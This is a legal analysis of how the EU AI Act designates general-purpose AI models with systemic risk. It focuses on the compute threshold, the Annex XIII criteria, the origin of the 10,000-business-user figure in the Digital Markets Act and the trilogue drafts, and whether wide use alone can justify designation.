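# Market reach and business-user counts as criteria for designating general-purpose AI models with systemic risk under the EU AI Act

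## How the AI Act singles out general-purpose models that pose systemic risk

The EU AI Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, is the European Union's general law on artificial intelligence. It entered into force on 1 August 2024, and its rules have begun to apply in stages since then. One chapter covers general-purpose AI models, the large models behind chatbots and similar products. Every company that puts such a model on the EU market must meet basic documentation and transparency duties. Models "with systemic risk" carry extra safety duties. Most enter that class because their training took more than a fixed amount of computation. The European Commission, the EU's executive, can also place a model there by decision, and it may consider, among other things, how many businesses and people in the EU use the model.

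### Models, systems and the companies behind them

The Act has separate rules for AI models and AI systems. The European Commission's *Article 3* page defines an AI system as a machine-based system that infers from its input how to generate outputs such as predictions, content, recommendations or decisions. A model is the trained component inside a system. For example, a chatbot is a system that uses a language model to compose its answers, and the same model may also be running in a bank's customer-service desk and a homework app.

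Under the AI Act, what a system's maker must do depends mostly on what the system is for. The European Commission's *AI Act* overview sets out four levels of risk. Practices at the top level, such as social scoring, are banned, and uses at the level below, such as sorting job applications or scoring credit, face strict rules. The rules for general-purpose models instead apply to the model itself, whatever its ultimate use, according to the Commission's question-and-answer document *General-Purpose AI Models in the AI Act*. Counting a model's users is a partial exception, because it makes the amount of use relevant, though not the purpose.

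Article 3(63) defines a general-purpose AI model as one that shows significant generality, can competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks, and can be built into a variety of downstream systems. The definition excludes models still in research or prototyping, before they reach the market. The Act sets no numerical threshold for generality, so the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) supplies one. A model meets the test if its training took more than 10^23 arithmetic operations and it can generate language, or images or video from text. The test is only indicative. For example, a model that took 10^24 operations to train but can only transcribe speech is not general-purpose, on the Commission's reading. The guidelines do not bind providers, and only the Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively, but the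 Commission has said that it will base its enforcement on them.

The three roles that matter here are model provider, downstream provider and deployer. Suppose a laboratory trains a language model and sells access to it over the internet. A software firm builds the model into a tool for reviewing contracts, and a law firm buys the tool. The laboratory is the model's provider because it developed the model and placed it on the market under its own name. The software firm is a downstream provider because it builds someone else's model into its own AI system. The law firm is a deployer, which the Bundesnetzagentur, the German network regulator, describes as anyone who uses an AI system under their own authority, except for personal, non-professional purposes. A company can hold more than one role. If the laboratory also runs a chatbot on its own model, it is the provider of both the model and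 the system.

Companies that supply a model in the EU have the same duties whether they are based in Paris, California or Hangzhou. The European Commission also treats the original developer as the model's provider when a downstream firm outside the EU builds the model into a product and sells that product in the EU. If the developer has clearly ruled out distribution and use in the EU, the downstream firm counts as the provider instead.

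Counting a model's users also depends on which versions are treated as the same model. The Commission considers a model to begin with its large pre-training run, which builds its general abilities, and to remain the same model through all later work by the same provider, including updated versions. Another company that modifies the model can become the provider of a new one. The Commission's rough threshold is a modification that uses more than a third of the computation that went into the original, and it conceded in 2025 that few modifications were that large.

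### Two tiers of duties, and when they began

Article 53 covers every provider of a general-purpose model. The provider must keep technical documentation and give it on request to national authorities or to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models. It must give downstream providers enough information to understand the model and meet their own duties. It must also have a policy for complying with EU copyright law and publish a summary of the content used to train the model. Providers that release a model under a free and open-source licence, with its parameters public, are exempt from the two documentation duties but not from those on copyright and training content.

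Article 55 adds a second tier of obligations for providers of systemic-risk models, who must also evaluate the models, assess and reduce the systemic risks, report serious incidents and protect the models against attack. The open-source exemption does not apply to these models. In its questions and answers, the European Commission noted that a provider may need to assess and mitigate risks before releasing such a model openly, because others can remove the safeguards more easily afterwards. Providers can use the voluntary General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published in July 2025, to show that they comply with either tier.

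Providers that breach the rules can be fined up to 3% of their worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, according to *General-Purpose Artificial Intelligence (GPAI) Models and GPAI Models with Systemic Risk* (Smith, Stanley and colleagues, 2024), a guide for American policymakers from the research institute RAND.

The duties of both tiers have applied since 2 August 2025, with special rules for models already on the market at that date. The Commission's powers to enforce these duties took effect on 2 August 2026, as Euronews reported in *EU rules on AI models become enforceable. What's going to change?* (2026). Until then, the Commission could not fine providers for breaching them.

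A week before the enforcement date, the EU made its first substantive amendment to the Act. The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) identifies it as Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, in force from 27 July 2026. The amendment is best known for postponing many of the rules for high-risk systems, but it left Articles 51 to 55 and Annex XIII unchanged. The final text of the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) amends Articles 50 and 56 but none in between, and it changes only Annexes I and VIII and adds Annex XIV. The Commission keeps its power to change the compute threshold, or the criteria in Annex XIII, by delegated act, a form of secondary legislation that Parliament or the Council can block.

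The amendment gave the AI Office sole charge of most AI systems that run on a model from the same corporate group, and of systems inside very large online platforms and search engines. The European Parliament and Council justified the step for platforms partly by their reach, so wide use is already one reason for central supervision elsewhere in the amended Act. But the change affects only who supervises a system and does not make any model a systemic-risk model.

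### The compute presumption

Under Article 51(1)(a), a general-purpose model counts as having systemic risk if it has high-impact capabilities. Article 3(64) defines these as capabilities that match or exceed those recorded in the most advanced general-purpose models. The standard rises as those models improve, so an unchanged model that meets it today may not meet it later. The European Commission has said that it does not understand the standard as a fixed level of ability.

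Such a standard is hard to apply directly, so under Article 51(2) a model is presumed to have high-impact capabilities once its training has used more than 10^25 floating-point operations (FLOPs). A FLOP is a single arithmetic step, such as multiplying two numbers, and a model's training compute is the total number of FLOPs used to make it. The threshold is a hundred times the European Commission's working threshold for a general-purpose model. In questions and answers published before the rules applied, the Commission estimated that a training run of this size cost tens of millions of euros.

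Training compute is typically proportional to the number of parameters (the adjustable values inside the model) multiplied by the number of training examples, so a single compute threshold can replace separate limits on model size and data size. According to the text on the European Commission's *Recital 111* page, the count includes not only the main training run but also fine-tuning and generating synthetic training data, when these are meant to improve the model's capabilities before release.

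In the AI Act's recitals, the numbered explanations at the head of the law, lawmakers described compute as one of the relevant approximations for a model's capabilities. They called the threshold an initial one and expected the Commission to adjust it and add benchmarks. The Commission has called compute an imperfect proxy. The threshold was still 10^25 as of 27 July 2026, according to the European Commission's *Article 51* page.

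The Act uses training compute as an approximation largely because of timing. According to the recital, people may understand a model's full capabilities better once it is on the market and deployers are working with it. That is too late for a rule meant to have providers look for dangers before release. Training on this scale, however, requires a company to reserve computing resources in advance, so providers can know before training ends whether a model will meet the threshold, as recital 112 notes.

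The European Commission expects providers to estimate a model's total compute before the large pre-training run starts. If the estimate is above the threshold, the provider must notify the Commission without delay and within two weeks at most, giving the estimate to two significant digits and explaining how it was calculated. If the estimate is below the threshold, the provider must keep monitoring the total in case later training pushes it above.

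A user count could not play the same role as training compute, because a model has no users before its release and a forecast of demand is much less reliable than a reservation of computer chips. Recital 111 does allow for thresholds that take account of how a provider will market a model or how many users it may affect, but nobody has yet set such a numerical threshold for notification.

Providers can, in principle, rebut the presumption. According to the European Commission's *Article 52* page, a provider may argue, along with its notification, that its model exceptionally presents no systemic risk despite crossing the threshold. The provider bears the burden of proof, and its extra duties continue while the Commission considers the case. The Commission says it accepts evidence that the model is well behind the frontier, but not safeguards, because a model that needs them still has risks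 to manage. Even if the provider succeeds, the Commission reserves the right to designate the model later, which would reimpose the extra duties.

### Designation by the Commission

Under Article 51(1)(b), a model also becomes a systemic-risk model if the Commission decides that it has "capabilities or an impact equivalent to" those of the high-impact models, taking into account the criteria in Annex XIII, which range from the size of the training data to the number of registered business users in the EU. The decision requires no minimum amount of compute, and the Commission can make it on its own initiative or after a formal warning, called a qualified alert, from the scientific panel that advises it.

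The words "or an impact" make this route broader than a finding that a model has high-impact capabilities. In Recital 111, lawmakers likewise named a "significant impact on the internal market due to its reach" as an alternative to such capabilities. The Act does not define reach, but in ordinary usage it means how widely people and businesses use the model. Smith and colleagues, in an otherwise careful summary, described the route only as a finding by the Commission that a model has high-impact capabilities even though it is below the threshold. On that account, a large number of users could matter only as a sign that the model is very capable.

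The Commission has also read the provision in the broader way. In its questions and answers, it gives two examples of systemic risk from the recitals: help with making chemical or biological weapons, and loss of control over autonomous models. Both risks come from what a model can do. But the Commission adds that some less advanced models may pose systemic risks through "reach, scalability, or scaffolding". Scaffolding is the software around a model that gives it tools and lets it work through a task in steps. The legal definition of systemic risk in Article 3(65) mentions reach, but it also describes the risk as specific to high-impact capabilities, so it is uncertain how far reach can justify a designation without them.

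Two hypothetical models illustrate the practical difference. One company trains a model with 2 × 10^25 FLOP and licenses it to a few hundred research institutes. Another trains a model with 5 × 10^24 FLOP and builds it into office software that half the firms in Europe use every day. The first company has to notify the Commission and take on the extra duties, while the second has only the Article 53 duties unless the Commission designates its model.

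It is not obvious that the Commission should designate a model because of its reach. The case for doing so depends on whether the extent of a model's use can indicate a risk that its training compute does not. If a model widely used for office work misreads contract terms or leaks what people type into it, the flaw affects many firms at once, and that effect can't be predicted from the compute figure. But a calendar application may have just as many users, and nobody would call it a systemic risk for that reason alone.

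## The designation criteria and the origin of the 10,000-business-user figure

A model without high-impact capabilities can join the systemic-risk class only if the Commission designates it. Annex XIII has seven criteria that the Commission must take into account when it does so. In shortened form, from the text on artificialintelligenceact.eu, they are:

- (a) the number of parameters;
- (b) the quality or size of the data set, measured for example in tokens, the words and word fragments that a language model processes;
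- (c) the training compute, in FLOP or estimated from the cost, time or energy that training took;
- (d) the kinds of input and output, such as text to image, or biological sequences;
- (e) benchmarks and evaluations of capabilities, including how well the model adapts to new tasks, its autonomy and scalability, and the tools it has access to;
- (f) whether the model's reach gives it a high impact on the internal market, which the Commission must presume once at least 10,000 registered business users established in the Union have had access to it;
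- (g) how many registered end-users it has.

Points (a) to (e) describe the model, and (f) and (g) describe its use. Points (a), (b) and (c) overlap heavily because parameters and training data largely determine training compute, although (b) also covers data quality. Point (d) lets the European Commission treat a model that handles biological sequences differently from one that writes emails. Only (e) concerns what the model can do when tested. In guidance on AI agents, which are systems that carry out tasks with some independence, the Commission wrote that a model's autonomy or tool use can be decisive in a designation, so in its view a single feature can determine the outcome, at least where capabilities are concerned. The division between model and use is imperfect because the tools a model can access depend partly on the product around it.

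Point (g) refers to the number of registered end-users but gives the Commission no threshold for judging that number. It also lacks the words "established in the Union", so on its face the count is worldwide.

### What the list leaves out

Both criteria on use measure the number of users. The list omits four other factors that might matter: whether other companies have integrated the model into their own systems, which sectors use it, how critical its functions are there, and how easily users could replace it. Under (f), 10,000 hairdressers who use a model to write social media posts count as much as 10,000 clinics that use one to summarise patient records.

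The Act mentions integration elsewhere, but not in a way that could serve as a criterion for designation. Under Article 3(63), every general-purpose model can be built into other systems, so this ability doesn't distinguish the few that pose systemic risk. Article 3(65), as reproduced by artificialintelligenceact.eu, defines systemic risk partly as something "that can be propagated at scale across the value chain", meaning the chain of companies from the model's developer to the firms that use the finished products. This describes how harm could spread but doesn't give the Commission anything to measure.

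The Commission could probably consider some of these facts under the opening words of point (f), because a model inside hospital software arguably has more impact on the internal market than one inside a quiz game with the same number of users. The Commission could also amend the annex by delegated act, but Article 52(4) gives it that power for "specifying and updating" the criteria. A provider might well argue that a new criterion about critical sectors goes further than an update.

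### The wording of point (f)

The presumption in (f) counts the businesses that a model "has been made available to", which requires only access. Elsewhere in the Act, making a model available means supplying it for distribution or use, whether for payment or free. If a provider offers six models through one interface and 12,000 European firms hold accounts, each model has arguably been made available to all 12,000, including an old one that almost nobody uses. On a literal reading, "has been" also covers firms that have since closed their accounts, so the total can never fall. Because the Commission regards a provider's updated versions of a model as one model, their users would be counted together, while a model from a new pre-training run would start from zero.

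"Registered" implies that someone has a record of the user, but lawmakers did not specify who. A bank that uses a model through a cloud company's marketplace may be registered with the cloud company but unknown to the model's provider.

The Act does not define "business user", and the term has at least three possible readings. The narrowest covers only developers who build products on the model. A broader reading covers any firm whose staff use the model, even if only to draft letters. The broadest also includes freelancers, such as a translator, who use an ordinary personal subscription for work. These readings could produce very different totals, and a provider's customer database may not distinguish freelancers from subscribers who use the model only for personal purposes.

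Whether a business user is "established in the Union" depends on where the business is, not where its customers are. A Lisbon company that uses the model counts even if it sells only to Brazil. A Californian company that builds an app on the model and has five million European customers does not count unless it also has an establishment in the EU.

Under (f), "shall be presumed" means that the Commission must presume a high impact on the internal market once a model reaches the business-user threshold. This is easy to overread because the compute rule has similar wording, but that rule leads directly to systemic-risk status unless the provider rebuts it. The presumption in (f) settles only one of seven criteria, and recital 111 calls for an "overall assessment" of them. Under Article 52(4), the Commission then "may" designate the model. Whether it could do so based on (f) alone is a separate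 legal question.

A provider also does not have to notify the European Commission when it signs up its 10,000th European business customer, because the notification duty on the Commission's Article 52 page covers only models that meet the capability condition. Reaching that number does not by itself change the model's legal status.

The Commission must start by presuming high impact when a model is above the figure, but it can still find high impact below the figure from other evidence. A model with 3,000 registered business users, all of them large software companies, could affect the market more than one used by 30,000 small businesses.

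### The figures in the Digital Markets Act

The number 10,000 was already in EU law before anyone proposed it for AI. The European Union's *Digital Markets Act* (2022) regulates "gatekeepers", very large companies that run services such as app stores, search engines and social networks. One part of the test for gatekeepers, in Article 3(2)(b), is whether a service had at least 45 million monthly active end users and at least 10,000 yearly active business users in the EU in the last financial year (text reproduced by the compliance firm Prighter in *Chapter 2 (Art. 3 - 4)*).

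The company must also have either an annual EU turnover of at least €7.5 billion in each of the last three financial years or a market value of at least €75 billion, and it must provide the same service in at least three member states. In its summary of the law, the Council of the EU lists the tests for size, end users and business users as requirements that a platform must meet together, so 10,000 business users alone are not enough to make a company a presumptive gatekeeper.

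In that law, the number also helps to show that a platform is an important gateway through which businesses reach their customers. If an app store removes a small game developer, the developer loses access to the people who buy its games. A law firm that uses a language model to summarise documents doesn't reach customers through it. The firm may still depend on the model, but not for access to customers, and there is no obvious reason to think that this kind of dependence becomes important at the same number of business users.

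### How the figure entered the AI Act

The European Parliament, the Council of member states and the Commission settled the final form of the AI Act in closed negotiations called "trilogues". Spain held the Council's presidency in the second half of 2023 and negotiated for the member states. The Council of the EU's *Preparation for the trilogue* (2023), a presidency note dated 17 October, contains the two user figures, so press and industry accounts of a Spanish proposal along these lines are correct.

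The presidency suggested a set of basic duties for all foundation models, the term then in use for large general models. "Very capable" foundation models would have extra duties, and training compute would be the main test of which models qualified. Further duties would apply to "GPAI systems at scale", meaning general-purpose products in wide use, on the ground that wide adoption may bring higher risks. The threshold for these was 10,000 registered business users, "i.e. developers", or 45 million registered end users. Both figures were in square brackets, which usually means that negotiators have not settled a point. Companies above either threshold would have had to assess and reduce risks, including systemic ones, and let vetted outside experts attack their systems to find weaknesses.

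The presidency cited no source for the figures in that passage, but the match with the Digital Markets Act is unlikely to be a coincidence. The Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online content, also uses 45 million users to identify very large platforms, but it has no threshold of 10,000 business users. *Regulating Foundation Models in the AI Act*, an analysis of the deal that followed in December, also traced parts of that deal to the two platform laws.

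The presidency, however, had changed the test in ways that would have allowed a start-up to meet it. Meeting either user threshold was enough, whereas the Digital Markets Act requires both. The presidency's version also counted registered users instead of active ones and dropped the turnover and market-value tests.

In the October note, the presidency expected counting users to be straightforward for a system offered through an API, the interface through which other software calls a model. For a system offered through a "library", apparently meaning software that users download and run themselves, it wrote that somebody still had to develop a method, and it wanted secondary legislation to supply one. The presidency also suggested another measure for foundation models, the number of high-risk AI applications built on each. Companies registering a high-risk system, such as one that sorts job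 applications, would have stated which foundation model it used. This would have given a rough measure of who relies on a model and for what, but it was not included in Annex XIII.

Industry objected to the package, though rarely to the user count in particular. *Regulation of Foundation Models / General Purpose AI in the EU AI Act* (2023), a joint statement by the European AI Forum and the companies Aleph Alpha, Lengoo and Nyonic, described the tier for widespread systems and criticised the proposal's reliance on specific metrics as neither practicable nor flexible. Its detailed arguments were all about compute. It favoured putting the heavier duties on closed models and largely sparing open ones. Google (2023) wanted the law to address new risks from new capabilities and to leave the choice of metrics to voluntary codes or similar forums. Neither position offered much basis for designating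 a model that was widely used but not unusually capable.

After the trilogue of 24 October, a deal on tiers seemed close, according to the law firm Taylor Wessing (2023). France, Germany and Italy then circulated a paper opposing stricter rules for the most capable models. TIME reported that they wanted the law to regulate AI primarily by how people use it.

The presidency's next text, in the Council of the EU's second note titled *Preparation for the trilogue* (2023), dated 28 November, gave reach its strongest role. Under this draft, a model would have had systemic risk if it had high-impact capabilities, if it had "a significant impact on the internal market due to its reach", or if the AI Office so decided. Having 10,000 registered business users established in the Union would have created a presumption of that impact, and 10^26 FLOP a presumption of high-impact capabilities. In either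 case, the provider would have had two weeks to notify the Commission and could have argued that its model exceptionally posed no systemic risk. The business-user threshold now applied to models instead of systems. The draft dropped the figure of 45 million end users and the remark that business users meant developers. Its annex, which guided only the AI Office's own decisions, covered parameters, data, training cost and performance benchmarks, but not reach.

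The member states' ambassadors approved a revised negotiating mandate on 1 December, according to Agence Europe's *Member States approve Presidency of EU Council's revised negotiating mandate*. By the decisive trilogue on 6 December, reach was no longer an independent route into the systemic-risk class. Under that day's draft, *Compromise proposal on general purpose AI models/general purpose AI systems* (2023), a model could enter the class only through its capabilities or by decision. The sentence about 10,000 business users had moved to a longer annex, where it was numbered 4 among lettered points and had an unclosed square bracket. Below it was a new item, "registered end-users", with no figure. The compute threshold had dropped from 10^26 to 10^25 FLOP.

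On 7 December, Open Future's *Final compromise language on GPAI systems and open source emerges* (2023) relayed a Euractiv report of the same arrangement, in which models above the compute threshold would receive the status automatically and qualitative decisions would use a list of criteria that included business users. After the political agreement of 8 December, Fortune (2023) described the 10,000 users as one possible metric among several, a role the figure has had ever since.

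These drafts do not explain the change. It may have been a concession to governments that wanted fewer companies in the stricter tier, though the lower compute threshold would have had the opposite effect. There is also a practical argument for the change, though it may not have been made at the time. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Heim and Koessler, 2024) suggested combining compute with user numbers to catch the most widely used models, but not using user numbers as an initial filter, since a model has no users before deployment. That is a good reason not to rely on user numbers for safety work that has to happen before release, but a weaker reason to have no notification duty based on them, since a provider can report its 10,000th business user within two weeks as easily as it can report a training run.

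### Traces of the earlier drafts

The drafting history explains why Article 51(1)(b) of the final law refers to "capabilities or an impact" equivalent to those in point (a), even though point (a) covers only capabilities. In the November draft, the comparison was with both points (a) and (b), and point (b) covered impact due to reach. The negotiators later removed reach as a separate ground but kept the word "impact".

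Recital 111 is similar. Its two alternatives, high-impact capabilities or a significant market impact through reach, follow the two grounds of the November draft almost word for word. The wording may be a leftover, or lawmakers may have wanted to keep the idea after removing it from the article; the drafts are consistent with both explanations.

The negotiators weakened the role of reach in the rule that classifies models but strengthened it in the definition of systemic risk behind that rule. The definition did not mention reach in November. The draft of 6 December required a systemic risk to have both a significant impact on the market due to the model's reach and actual or foreseeable negative effects on matters such as health, safety or fundamental rights. The final Article 3(65) replaced "and" with "or", so reach is now an alternative to those effects. These opposite changes make it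 difficult to infer a single intention from the drafting history.

### Registered and active users in four hard cases

The change from "active" to "registered" altered which businesses are counted. Under the Digital Markets Act, a business user must use the service to be counted, and it counts once a year however often it does so, according to the annex text from Prighter. The law defines activity separately for each type of platform. On an online marketplace, for example, a business must have listed at least one item or concluded a transaction during the year, according to Prighter's *Specific definitions* page. Point (f) of Annex XIII specifies no period and no test of activity. This makes it simpler to apply, since a provider can check its customer list without studying how customers used the model. However, the count can include registered firms that never use the model and leave out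 unregistered firms that use it every day.

If a provider offered a free month's access at trade fairs, and 10,000 European firms created accounts but never logged in, a literal reading of (f) would require the Commission to presume that the model has a high impact on the internal market. Under the Digital Markets Act's rule for marketplaces, the count would be zero. The provider could presumably respond with its usage records, because legal presumptions can normally be rebutted with evidence. But the annex has no procedure for this, and the rebuttal in Article 52(2) is only for models that meet the capability condition.

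Downloadable weights produce the opposite error. Anyone can copy the model's parameters from a public website and run them on their own machines without signing up. Half the banks in Europe could be running the model, and it could still have no registered business users or end-users, so the counts under (f) and (g) would both be zero. If the website requires an account, the users are registered with the website, and one download may serve a company of 50,000 people. The Spanish presidency noticed this "library" problem in October 2023, but lawmakers did not put a method for handling it into the annex. The Commission would have to show a high impact under the opening words of (f), without relying on the presumption.

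When a provider sells through a reseller, the number of registered business users depends on whether businesses registered only with the reseller count. For example, a company might hold a single account with the model's provider and sell access to 15,000 European businesses. The Digital Markets Act counts each distinct business account as one user, according to the text on Prighter's *Annex C* page. Where a service has no business accounts, it counts by undertaking, the term in EU competition law for an economic unit that may contain several companies. On that approach, the reseller is one user. But the purpose of (f) is to identify models with a wide effect on the market, and 15,000 businesses can use this one. "Made available to" is broad enough to include them, if registration with the reseller is sufficient. The case is harder if the company builds the model into its own accounting software,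 because its customers then receive an AI system, while (f) refers to a model. Counting only the provider's direct accounts would also give providers an incentive to sell through intermediaries, so the broader reading seems better, although the text does not require it.

A hospital group with 80 sites is one business user if it signs one contract and opens one account. If each hospital opens its own account, counting by account gives 80 business users, while counting by undertaking still gives one. The same doctors may be using the same model for the same patients under either arrangement. Eighty unrelated florists, each with an account, would add 80 to the total by either method. A public hospital may not be a "business" in ordinary speech, but the Digital Markets Act would probably cover it, because its definition of a business user includes anyone acting in a professional capacity who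 serves end users.

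## Whether wide use alone can make a model systemic in law

Can the European Commission designate a general-purpose AI model as having systemic risk if it is widely used but less capable than newer models? An older, mid-sized language model might, for example, have been trained with 3 × 10^24 FLOP, which is below the compute threshold, and score lower than newer models on every benchmark. If 50,000 registered businesses in the EU still use it to draft letters, summarise documents and sort customer complaints, it has five times the number of business users at which the Commission must presume a high impact on the internal market.

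Annex XIII requires the Commission to take a model's users into account. It is less clear whether, if the Commission considers all seven criteria in the annex and finds nothing unusual about what the model can do, it can still designate the model because so many firms use it.

### The argument from impact

The argument that the Commission may do this has four premises:

1. Article 51(1)(b), in the European Commission's consolidated text, allows designation for "capabilities or an impact" equivalent to the high-impact capabilities in point (a). Impact is therefore an alternative to capabilities.
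2. Under Annex XIII(f), wide business use creates a presumption of high impact on the internal market.
3. Lawmakers wrote that systemic risks "increase with model capabilities and model reach", in the text on the European Commission's *Recital 110* page.
4. In recital 111, they gave "significant impact on the internal market due to its reach" as an alternative to high-impact capabilities.

If the argument works, the Commission can designate the older model for its impact, whatever its capabilities.

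The first premise is the strongest. The 10^25 FLOP threshold only creates a presumption, so a model that matches the frontier has high-impact capabilities under point (a) even if it was trained with less compute. If designation for impact also required frontier capabilities, the words "or an impact" would cover no models beyond those already covered by point (a). Courts usually try to avoid interpretations that make part of a law redundant.

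The first two premises use different standards, though. The annex presumes a *high* impact, while the article requires an impact *equivalent* to something in point (a), which doesn't mention impact. Recital 111 helps a little. In the European Commission's copy, it refers to the capabilities or impact "captured by the set threshold", which presumably means the impact of models trained with more than 10^25 FLOP. If the leading models each had a million business users in the EU, an older model with 50,000 might have a high impact but not an equivalent one. The Commission would have to make that comparison itself, because the presumption in (f) doesn't cover it.

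The third premise doesn't show that wide use alone is enough, because a risk can increase with two things and still require one of them. Wind, for example, makes a forest fire worse only if there is already a fire. The examples in recital 110 are better evidence. They include the spread of illegal, false or discriminatory content, harmful bias, and the disruption of critical sectors, as well as weapons development and models that copy themselves. A model doesn't need frontier capabilities to produce false or discriminatory text, so lawmakers seem to have had in mind at least some harms that an ordinary model can cause.

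### The argument from the definition

The argument that wide use alone is not enough starts from Article 3(65), which defines systemic risk as a risk "specific to the high-impact capabilities of general-purpose AI models". Under Article 3(64), only models at the frontier have such capabilities. A widely used older model lacks them, so its risks cannot be specific to them and it poses no systemic risk as the Act defines the term. It would be strange to class it among "general-purpose AI models with systemic risk".

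Under Article 3(65), a systemic risk must be specific to high-impact capabilities. It must also have a significant impact on the Union market, either because of the models' reach or because of actual or foreseeable harm to matters such as health, safety or fundamental rights. On this reading, reach can show that a risk is large enough to count, but it can't replace high-impact capabilities.

Other provisions also indicate that a model's status should depend on its risk. The rebuttal in Article 52(2) depends on showing that a model presents no systemic risks, and Article 52(5) lets the provider of a designated model ask the Commission to reassess whether the model still presents them. If the Commission designated the older model, Article 55 would require its provider to assess and mitigate systemic risks, and the provider could reply that, by definition, there were none.

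Hacker, Edwards and Kasirzadeh (2025) argue in *AI, Digital Platforms, and the New Systemic Risk* that high-impact capabilities are necessary but not sufficient for systemic risk. They think that even a frontier model should not be classified as having systemic risk if it cannot cause such a risk, for instance because its safeguards are nearly perfect. The Commission disagrees with them about safeguards, but it has made a similar claim that high-impact capabilities are necessary, which is the claim that matters for the older model.

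*Regulating Uncertainty* (Carey, 2025) treats all the criteria in Annex XIII as indicators of high-impact capabilities. User numbers are poor evidence of what a model can do, since a model may be popular because it is cheap or comes with software that firms already have. Carey's reading also leaves out the words "or an impact", which follow "capabilities" in the annex's opening sentence. The article also gives a threshold of one million end-users, which does not appear in the Act. Carey is more persuasive in arguing that the Act doesn't settle whether the Commission may rely on only some of the criteria, or how much weight each should have. Even if a model can be designated for its impact, it is therefore unclear how many ordinary results on the other criteria would outweigh a large user count.

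### How far recitals can help

Two of the four premises in favour of designation come from recitals, which have limited force in EU law. The usual authority for this is the Court of Justice's *Deutsches Milch-Kontor* judgment (2005). A German company had exported cheese to Yugoslavia in 1990 and received an export refund, which covered the difference between European and world prices. The customs office later demanded the money back because the cheese was meant for processing. According to one recital in the relevant regulation, the refund for cheeses "is calculated for products intended for direct consumption", and the German court was unsure whether this excluded the company's cheese.

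The Court of Justice held that it did not. The judges wrote that a preamble has no binding legal force, and that nobody can rely on it to depart from a law's provisions or to interpret them in a way clearly contrary to their wording. They cited two 1998 judgments, *Nilsson* and *Manfredi*, for the same rule. Cheese for processing could therefore qualify for the refund if it fitted one of the listed product codes.

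Recitals still matter when a law's wording is unclear. The British government's explanatory notes to the *European Union (Withdrawal) Act 2018* (2018) describe the usual method, which is to start with the meaning of the words and, if they are ambiguous, look to the recitals, among other things, for the law's purpose.

So recital 111 can't add a way into the systemic-risk class that the articles don't contain. If "specific to the high-impact capabilities" clearly excludes the older model, the recital can't bring it back in. But it can help a court interpret "an impact" in Article 51(1)(b), because those words are in the article and their meaning is uncertain. It can also help the court choose between possible meanings of "specific".

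Recital 111 could support either side. The sentence that offers market impact as an alternative to high-impact capabilities begins "Since systemic risks result from particularly high capabilities", so a provider could quote the first half and the Commission the second. Under the cheese judgment, however, the provider can't use the recital to remove "or an impact" from Article 51, and the Commission can't use it to remove "specific" from Article 3.

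### Three readings of "specific"

The result for the older model therefore depends on the meaning of a single adjective, which Hacker and colleagues say can be read in at least three ways.

On the first reading, "specific" describes a category of risk, such as help with cyberattacks, disinformation or discrimination. A category counts as systemic only if it is peculiar to the most advanced models. The older model would probably make false statements in its summaries and treat some customers' complaints unfairly. Models of every level of ability have such faults, so the Commission could not designate the older model. But less capable models can also give some help with cyberattacks or biological weapons, as Hacker and colleagues point out, so even those categories might fail the test. Lawmakers can hardly have meant to exclude the dangers they described at length in recital 110.

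The second reading applies "specific" to the level of risk. The Act defines risk as the combination of the probability of harm and its severity, so a risk is specific to high-impact capabilities if that combination is significantly greater in the most advanced models than in less advanced ones. Help with biological weapons would qualify if an old model could offer only textbook chemistry and a new one could guide an attacker through the difficult steps, even though the category of risk is the same in both.

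The older model is outside the class on this reading too. Suppose it puts a false figure into one of every 200 summaries and the newest models do so in one of every 1,000. The risk per summary is lower at the frontier, so it is not specific to frontier capabilities. The older model's use by 50,000 firms does not change this, because the definition ties the risk to capabilities, and a fair comparison of capabilities has to assume the same amount of use. Hacker and colleagues write that a risk that is about the same in more and less advanced models is not systemic "even if the risk level itself is high in absolute terms". The older model also adds little to the risks that do increase sharply at the frontier.

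On the third reading, a risk need only be specific to capabilities that the most advanced models *have*, even if many other models have them too. Writing text is one such capability, so false statements and large-scale discrimination could be systemic risks. The Commission could then designate the older model if it also showed that the model had a significant impact on the market and that the harm could spread along the value chain. The user count would help show market impact, and the spread of harm would be easier to show if some of the 50,000 businesses had built the model into their own products.

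The market condition could be a separate obstacle. If "Union market" refers only to economic interests, it is hard to show that biased complaint handling has a significant impact, because the harm is mostly to people's dignity and equal treatment. Hacker and colleagues prefer a broader meaning in which fundamental rights are part of the legal order that makes up the market, though they admit the wording is not conclusive. The Commission might not need that argument for a widely used model, because point (f) lets it presume an impact on the internal market from the number of business users.

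### Why the second reading prevails, and why its proponents regret it

Hacker and colleagues conclude that the second reading prevails, although they would prefer a more open definition. That reading fits the Act's general definition of risk and recital 110, under which systemic risks increase gradually with capabilities. They argue against the third reading because the Code of Practice describes the relevant capabilities narrowly, with examples such as offensive hacking, and because the Commission assumes in its guidelines that high-impact capabilities are distinctive of the most advanced models. They also note that Article 51 ties such capabilities to benchmarks and compute, which would make little sense for something as common as writing text.

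These reasons differ in legal weight. The argument from Article 51 matters most, because the Code is voluntary and the guidelines do not bind a court. That argument is good for point (a) and paragraph 2 but weaker for point (b), where impact is an alternative to capabilities. The appeal to recital 110 is also selective, because the same sentence states that systemic risks increase with reach. That part could support a version of the second reading in which the level of risk depends on both how many people use a model and what it can do. However, Article 3(65) ties the risk to capabilities first and only then mentions reach, so a court would have to interpret the Act generously to accept this version.

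Hacker and colleagues regret this result because they consider the definition a conceptual error. In their view, less advanced models can also cause large and lasting harm. Their examples include image models well behind the frontier that people use to make sexualised fake pictures of real women and men, and old AI systems in banks that keep failing. They also object to a "moving target problem". Suppose the older model was at the frontier and had systemic-risk status when its provider released it, with 2,000 business users. It may since have lost that status because competitors released better models, although its faults are the same and 25 times as many businesses now depend on it. And if progress stalled for a while, nobody could be sure which models were the "most advanced".

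They propose separating two questions that the Act treats as one, namely what a systemic risk is and which providers should have the duties of Article 55. Lawmakers could define the risk without reference to the most advanced models, then explicitly limit the duties by criteria such as training compute, benchmark results, release date or company size. A small provider might then be exempt because the duties would cost it too much, even if its model posed a systemic risk. This would require amending the Act, and the amendment that took effect in July 2026 kept the definition's link to high-impact capabilities.

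### The Commission's own statements

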